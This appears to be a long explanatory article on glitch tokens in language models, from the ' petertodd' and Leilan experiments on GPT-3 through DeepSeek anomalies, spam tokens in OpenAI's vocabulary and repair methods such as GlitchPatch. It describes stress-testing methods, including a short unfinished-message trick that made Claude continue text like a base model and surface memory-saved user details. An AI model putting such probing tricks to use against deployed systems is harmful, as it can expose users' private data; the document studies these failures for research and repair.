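Watkins spent part of the remaining time studying the substitutions. He combined 96 ways of making a request with 48 kinds of text, from psalms to customer complaints, and recorded which name text-davinci-003 was about to write in place of " petertodd". " Skydragon" and " Leilan" were the most likely, each averaging about 22 percent of the top-five probability. The name varied with the request. A beautiful psalm was typically about Leilan, a futuristic blurb about Skydragon, and a warning meant to assist "evil plans for world domination" about Ultron. The model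 seems to have chosen whatever name suited the request, rather than giving " petertodd" a fixed identity. This doesn't explain why the names were so often glitch tokens. When asked for a poem about an invented name, text-davinci-003 wrote it without substituting another.

### The archetype hypothesis

By this time Watkins had an explanation, which he called "admittedly vague". In Carl Jung's psychology, an archetype is a figure that recurs in myths and stories everywhere. Watkins proposed that GPT-3 had learned at least two from its training text, a trickster or shadow and a great mother goddess, and that each corresponded to a direction in the space of embeddings. He suggested that the embeddings of " petertodd" and " Leilan" had somehow ended up pointing along those directions, so putting either token in a prompt pushed the whole answer toward the corresponding archetype.

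The mechanism is plausible, since Alex Turner and colleagues had shown that adding a suitable list of numbers to GPT-2's intermediate calculations could turn its output towards weddings or anger. A misplaced embedding might have a similar effect. But testing the hypothesis would have required GPT-3's unreleased embeddings. In GPT-J, someone who looked up the nearest neighbours of " petertodd" found only innocuous tokens. Readers pointed out that anyone could run a cleaner experiment on an open model by adding a token, leaving it untrained and observing how the model responded to it.

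Watkins's largest body of evidence was a set of 600 interviews with " Leilan", in which GPT-4 wrote the questions and GPT-3 the answers. He found the character coherent across the passages he read. But for each interview, GPT-3 was given an introduction stating that Leilan had surfaced inside an AI system, that a popular theory tied her to an archetype, and that she brought out themes of lunar goddesses and compassion. Any model given that introduction would be expected to produce a coherent character. When Watkins ran the same code on GPT-3.5, which splits the name into ordinary pieces, the character "noticeably disintegrated". This may have happened because GPT-3.5 lacked the token, or because it differed from GPT-3 in other ways. Watkins wondered whether he was experiencing pareidolia, the tendency to see patterns where there are none.

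With GPT-3 no longer available, he turned to older models that share its vocabulary. For *Exploring the petertodd / Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J*, published in December 2024, he collected 250 completions of each of three prompts from two sizes of GPT-2 and from GPT-J. One prompt began "The archetypes ' Leilan' and ' petertodd' represent, respectively". He then had three chatbots summarise the results. In the summaries, Leilan was again feminine and spiritual, but " petertodd" was now mostly a king, an administrator or an average man, and only sometimes a villain. A separate request for lists of associated words produced more of the hostile terms.

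The design makes even this mild contrast doubtful, since the prompts describe both names as archetypes and one of them asks for a pair. The summaries had a similar problem. GPT-4o treated one batch as mainly about Leilan and inferred what " petertodd" might "hypothetically" stand for by assuming it was her opposite.

### Evasion, or a missing word

People readily used terms such as "evasion" for these answers, and some compared the models to people avoiding a painful subject. A reader who tried to reproduce the evasions in ChatGPT before its February change found a simpler explanation. Asked "What is 龍喚士?", one of the Puzzle & Dragons tokens, ChatGPT said that it hadn't been given enough information. When told to repeat the original question, it wrote "What is?" Judging by that answer, the token had contributed nothing, so asking for clarification was a sensible response to an incomplete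 question.

This explanation doesn't cover every case. Around the same time, ChatGPT answered a request for a poem about " petertodd" with a poem about itself. Watkins suspected that the model had in effect been asked for a poem about nothing, but he soon ruled that out. Similar-looking strings didn't produce poems about ChatGPT either. An invisible token also doesn't explain the differences between " petertodd" and " gmaxwell". Glitch tokens seem to have ranged from carrying almost no information to carrying a faint and sometimes misleading meaning.

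### What people concluded

LessWrong reviews older posts each year to see which have lasted. In the review for 2023, a reviewer argued that the first glitch-token post shows how alien a language model can be when given input unlike anything in its training, even though a chatbot is easy to mistake for something human-like in normal use. A person who sees an unknown symbol doesn't reply "You are a banana". The reviewer granted that the comparison may be unfair, because a person can break a strange symbol down into lines and shapes, while the model receives a token whole.

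The same reviewer warned against hindsight, saying that the failures seem unsurprising once someone has explained under-training, but few people would have predicted them from a list of tokens. This is a fair point about the insults and the spelled-out proclamations. It applies less to the failure to repeat a string, which anyone who had thought about an untrained embedding might have expected.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety writer who founded LessWrong, praised the work for a different reason. He said he hadn't checked it in detail, but he liked that Rumbelow and Watkins had used technical tools to find oddities inside a model and then matched them to odd behaviour. He thought this resembled the outlook of a good security engineer, who looks for ways a system will break instead of imagining how it will work. Another reader asked whether it was wiser to keep such failures private until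 OpenAI declared a model reliable, so that the company couldn't quietly fix them first. The reply was that OpenAI had already released the models and that publishing their weaknesses could only help.

Other readers didn't see why the findings drew so much attention. One was puzzled that the post was the tenth most highly rated in LessWrong's history when it described "just some oddity of the tokenization process". Another replied that Yudkowsky hadn't meant the result was especially impressive, only that people should be doing a lot of this kind of searching. In the comments on the " petertodd" study, a sceptic proposed assuming by default that GPT-3 was producing more or less random text for a token it had never learned. The comparisons with "petertogg" and " gmaxwell" suggest that the text wasn't random, but they don't undermine the sceptic's wider point that it may not have a deep explanation.

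The sceptics are probably right about the cause, but the reviewer's lesson still holds. These tokens were under-trained because they were rare, and users were unlikely to type them for the same reason, so someone could have had thousands of pleasant conversations with ChatGPT without encountering one. Good behaviour in those conversations was therefore weak evidence about what the model would do with rare input. Glitch tokens are an easy case to check because the vocabulary was small enough for two researchers to test every entry, whereas nobody can test every unusual combination of ordinary words.

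The evidence is much weaker for the idea that " petertodd" exposed a hidden aim in the models. Such an aim should hold steady when the wording changes, but this character went from anti-hero to hero between versions of GPT-3, and was replaced by a goddess or a robot depending on whether the prompt asked for a psalm or a warning. The menacing lines also have familiar origins. One in Watkins's collection, about a thing that feels no pity and won't stop until you are dead, closely follows a speech from *The Terminator*, and a reader recognised others as Chuck Norris jokes with the name changed.

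## Glitch tokens in later models, 2023 to 2026

Changing a model's vocabulary removes its old glitch tokens but can introduce new ones. In the spring of 2023, Adam Yedidia and Martin Fell each searched the larger vocabulary that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share, and found other strings that the models could not repeat, including "SmartyHeaderCode". The new vocabulary also contains " davidjl", which comes from r/counting, a source of earlier glitch tokens, and Willison recorded GPT-4 misreading it.

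### DeepSeek-V3 and r1

The next well-documented search covered two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V3 is a chat model, and r1 is a version of V3 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, a LessWrong post from January 2025, describes about a day of testing. The author removed entries with non-standard characters, which cut the vocabulary from 128,000 tokens to 70,698, and asked V3 twice to repeat each remaining token, using slightly different prompts. The author then discarded trivial differences, such as an extra space, and sorted the other failures by hand.

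Many of the tokens that failed were word fragments. V3 turned "CHANTABILITY" into "MERCHANTABILITY", a word found in software licences. GPT-4o, which has a different vocabulary, also mishandles this fragment and has spelled it "Chanceability".

The author found no origin for the token " Nameeee". When told to repeat it, V3 wrote arrows, an emoji or "MR". In other prompts, the result depended on context. The question "Who is John Nameeee?" produced answers about John McCain, John the Baptist and "John MP3", and a request to add Nameeee to Nameeee could become "one plus one". V3 seems to have replaced the token with whatever suited the sentence, much as text-davinci-003 replaced " petertodd" with a goddess or a robot.

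V3 replaced some other tokens with words loosely related to their meaning. "kasarangang" means "moderate" in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, and V3 sometimes replaced it with "temperature" or "°C". The author attributes this to the word's frequent use in descriptions of climate on the Cebuano Wikipedia.

The reasoning model r1 uses a special marker to end its reasoning and begin its answer. It sometimes treated " Nameeee" as this marker, broke off its reasoning and continued incoherently, a failure that was not possible in earlier models. When prompted with only a single glitch token, r1 often answered a very specific arithmetic question that it had not been given. The author guessed that the special markers and the least familiar tokens have similar embeddings, but had not yet checked.

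The search missed some tokens. A reader pointed out that the quotation marks in the prompts could change how the tokenizer split the text. "_POSTSUPERSCRIPT" is a single token, but the tokenizer splits it when a quotation mark precedes it, so the test never gave the model that token. The reader found that DeepSeek consistently described the token as a "^" symbol. The initial filter also removed nearly all the Chinese entries, which make up a large part of the vocabulary.

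### Spam in OpenAI's vocabulary

OpenAI's next vocabulary, o200k, has about 200,000 tokens and arrived with GPT-4o in May 2024. Its main problem was its Chinese tokens. Many Chinese words and phrases have their own tokens, and so do many spam slogans, because spam websites repeat them often enough for byte-pair encoding to merge them. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) uses experts' labels of the Chinese tokens to estimate how much spam the training data contained. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026) that the study found 96 of the 100 longest Chinese tokens came from gambling, pornography or pirated video.

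OpenAI does not publish GPT-5's embeddings, but in August 2025 it released gpt-oss, a pair of open models that use almost the same vocabulary. Their embeddings can help identify tokens that were barely trained. About 936 tokens have embeddings with a norm (distance from zero) close to 2, while the largest norms, for tokens such as " accordingly" and " code", are above 240. Weight decay probably shrank the smallest embeddings because their tokens never occurred in training.

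That group reveals little about OpenAI's data, because it consists almost entirely of reserved markers and single bytes. The spam tokens have norms at the high end of the range. One that roughly means "colour entertainment lottery" has a norm of about 208. If it had never appeared in training, its norm should have shrunk like those of the reserved tokens.

A small norm is uncertain evidence that a token was absent from the training data. One reader of the analysis objected that this inference assumes OpenAI applied weight decay in a particular way and kept the input and output embeddings separate. Many other things can also affect a norm.

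Asking the models what a token means is a more direct test. A model does not see the letters inside a token, so it can translate the token only if it has met it in use during training. GPT-5 and four smaller OpenAI models each made four attempts to translate each of 49 of the Chinese tokens with the largest norms. GPT-5 was right every time on 18 of them and wrong every time on 19. All five models always recognised the name of a Chinese military website and always failed on the "colour entertainment lottery" token, despite its large norm. Some of the spam therefore almost certainly reached GPT-5's training text, while other phrases appeared there too rarely for the model to learn them, or not at all. Anthropic's Claude 4, used as a control, translated all 49 correctly.

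GPT-5 also failed the original test from 2023. When told to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it wrote the word for "people" in Malayalam, a language of southern India. The answer was wrong but close in meaning, which suggests that the token had received a little training.

### When the models wrote the spam themselves

In the cases so far, the model mishandled a glitch token that a user had typed, but in 2026 such tokens began to appear in answers to people who had never typed them. In the thread *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 reported on OpenAI's developer forum that Codex, the company's coding agent, had put gambling phrases into its messages and into a file. Both cases seemed to involve the command Codex uses to edit code. The user who started another thread, *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, translated some of the phrases, including "Everyday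 Win Lottery Number Tracking". The problem stopped when that user removed two settings that control how a model calls outside tools.

According to 爱范儿, the phrases spread from Codex in January to OpenAI's developer interface in February, and to the titles ChatGPT gives conversations in August. When a user of a Chinese forum asked whether a reseller's service had been hacked, others congratulated the user, saying the gambling advertisements proved that the model really was GPT. OpenAI's support staff said on 25 July that the company knew of the problem and expected future models to fix it. The phrases had become less common by September but had not disappeared.

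爱范儿 suggests that the model that writes the titles sometimes fails to stop. It should produce an end-of-text marker after a complete title. If it doesn't, it has to choose another token, and the title may continue with a related foreign word, a piece of the model's own reasoning or an advertisement. Two examples support this explanation. One title about filling in a person's level of education ended with part of the Armenian word for "level". Another, for a comic strip, continued with a note in English that the title must be in Chinese and one to four words long.

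They don't explain why advertisements came next so often. 爱范儿 says the model treats all the tokens it never learned as the same gibberish, and that most of these tokens are spam. But training lowers the output score of a token that never appears, so a model that has failed to stop should still be very unlikely to choose one. The translation results may resolve this difficulty, because some spam tokens did receive training. The vocabulary can't be the whole cause, because one developer who kept finding junk after correct function calls never saw it with GPT-4.1, which uses the same vocabulary.

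### Strange output without a glitch token

People have also used the term "glitch token" for failures that may have nothing to do with a model's vocabulary. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports about GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 as evidence that glitch tokens persist in current models, but neither report is good evidence of this.

The GPT-6 report is a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum that ChatGPT 6 repeated tokens in an endless loop. Loops can also start from ordinary words. In *"are" you chewing my tokens?*, a user of the code editor Cursor describes Claude Opus 4.6 filling its reasoning with about a thousand copies of "are". A reply called this a known issue that had also affected DeepSeek and Codex. Every model is trained on "are", so a loop alone does not show that ChatGPT 6 has a glitch token.

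*Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) reports that a very short message that introduced further text and then broke off could make Claude continue the message instead of answering it. The continuations included stories, mathematical proofs and invented conversations. Hruss at first wondered whether they were other people's prompts, but concluded that Claude was behaving like a base model. If the message introduced a proof, Claude wrote one. The effect persisted when the wording changed in this way, so it seems to depend on the message's unfinished form. Nobody in the discussion traced it to a particular token.

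Nicholls (2026), in *What Claude Saw Below*, collected several hundred of these continuations. One was an accurate short biography of his late father, and others reworked details that Claude's memory feature had saved about him. He thought it very unlikely that the text was leaked from other users' conversations, because the invented users wrote in Claude's style. The trick began to circulate on 27 July 2026 and mostly stopped working for him after 2 August. Anthropic had made no public comment, so the exact cause remains uncertain.

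Software faults can also make a language model produce nonsense. In February 2024, ChatGPT wrote meaningless sequences of words for some users. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes this to an update that made some graphics chips calculate incorrectly. The repair did not change the model's vocabulary.

### From hand searches to automatic ones

Researchers had meanwhile made the search for real glitch tokens more systematic. GlitchHunter, from 2024, looks for them in clusters of similar embeddings. Its developers asked the model not only to repeat each token but also to spell it and count its characters. GlitchMiner, presented at AAAI in 2026, went back to testing repetition alone. It uses gradients to search the vocabulary for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what to write, so it doesn't have to test every token.

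Kunsheng Tang, who led *GlitchPatch*, also led a 2026 USENIX Security paper that introduced GlitchQuiz, which asks for the same three tasks in more varied wording, and GlitchEdit, which repairs a glitch token by changing its embedding. Other repairs adjust the model's intermediate calculations or add a small trained component. All these repairs alter the model's internals, which a company may not want to do after testing and deploying the model.

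### Repairing a token by respelling it

GlitchPatch changes the model's input and leaves the model itself unchanged. Tang and colleagues give the example of the glitch token "fortawesome". When asked about "fort awesome", with a space, the model correctly described a library of icons. Without the space, it described a game about building forts. The tokenizer turns "fortawesome" into a single token that the model learned badly.

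Tang and colleagues tried to fix glitch tokens in two models by deleting the merge rules that create them, so that the tokenizer leaves those strings in smaller pieces, but this made both models worse. In Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the glitch token "rastructure" is also a step in building the normal token "Infrastructure". Without the rule, "Infrastructure" breaks into three pieces and fails the tests as well. Across the vocabulary, deleting the rules repaired 41 percent of Qwen's glitch tokens but broke 6.5 percent of its normal ones. Because normal tokens are far more numerous, the share of the vocabulary that failed rose from 11.86 to 12.74 percent.

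GlitchPatch therefore keeps every rule and edits the tokenizer's output, replacing each known glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that spells exactly the same text. "Infrastructure" stays a single token because the program replaces "rastructure" only when it is a separate token.

A string can have many such spellings, and the shortest is not always the best. The program first ranks them by how often their pieces, and neighbouring pairs of pieces, have caused failures in small tests. It then tries up to eight of them in full prompts. A candidate must pass one test each of repetition, spelling and counting, and receives a score from twelve further prompts:

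U = F/12 − 2R/P − 0.02A/8

F is the number of prompts that failed with the original token and now succeed, P is the number that succeeded originally, R is the number of those that now fail, and A is the number of extra tokens. Suppose the original token succeeded on 6 prompts, and a new spelling fixes 5 of the others, breaks 1 and adds 2 tokens. The score is 5/12 − 2/6 − 0.005, or about 0.08. This is above the program's threshold of 0.05, so the spelling goes on to a last round of four new prompts. If it had broken 2 prompts, the score would have been negative.

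On ten open models, this procedure repaired 85.10 percent of the glitch tokens on average and cut the share of the vocabulary that failed from 14.88 to 2.27 percent. The best of three rival methods repaired 70.73 percent. Most of the benefit comes from choosing a spelling for each token separately, since undoing the last merge of the same tokens repaired only about 40 percent.

The repair also helped with tasks outside the tests, raising average accuracy from 45.2 to 67.8 percent on prompts built around glitch tokens, such as questions about a named thing or code that used the string as a variable. Tang and colleagues also report fewer unsafe answers after the repair. On four standard benchmarks, the repair made almost no difference because only 1.9 percent of the questions contained a glitch token. The program applied a replacement in 489 cases, correcting 5 wrong answers and making 2 right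 answers wrong.

Some tokens have no alternative spelling, including about 5 percent of Qwen's glitch tokens. Developers also have to rebuild the list of replacements whenever they retrain the model or change its vocabulary.

### How many glitch tokens there are

*GlitchPatch* reports failure rates of 12 to almost 20 percent of a vocabulary before repair, far higher than earlier figures. The tokens that Land and Bartolo confirmed in GPT-J in 2024 were about 0.4 percent of its vocabulary, and Rumbelow and Watkins's two lists together came to 0.7 percent.

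Much of the difference comes from the definition of a glitch token. Tang and colleagues classify a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. A model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters, because it receives the word as a single token. The table shows how the rates change when repetition is the only test.

| Model | Fail repetition | Fail any of the three tests | Fail any test after repair |
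|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 9.6% | 19.5% | 3.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 17.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.3% | 13.8% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.8% | 12.4% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8% | 11.9% | 1.5% |

Even the first column is many times higher than the 2024 figures. Land and Bartolo tested only the most suspicious 2 percent of each vocabulary, so they could not have found more than that. Their standard for a failure was also much stricter than GlitchPatch's, which counts any answer that doesn't match the string exactly. The fragments that Rumbelow and Watkins called "merely confused" can easily fail GlitchPatch's test.

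A comparison of the two Llama models suggests that many of the failures reflect a model's general ability. The models share a vocabulary, but the larger one has 6,148 fewer glitch tokens, and about half of that difference consists of tokens that failed only the counting test. If poor training of particular entries were the main cause, a larger model from the same release would probably not be so much better at counting letters.

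Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80 percent of each vocabulary passes the counting test, so the failures belong to particular tokens. But some strings are harder to count than others, for instance because they are longer, which would also make particular tokens fail. Their stronger defence is that GlitchPatch still repairs 82 percent of the tokens, and still outperforms its rivals, when only repetition is tested.

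However, a high repair rate does not show that the tokens were under-trained. Splitting a string into smaller pieces makes it easier for the model to spell and count, even if the whole token appeared millions of times in the training data.
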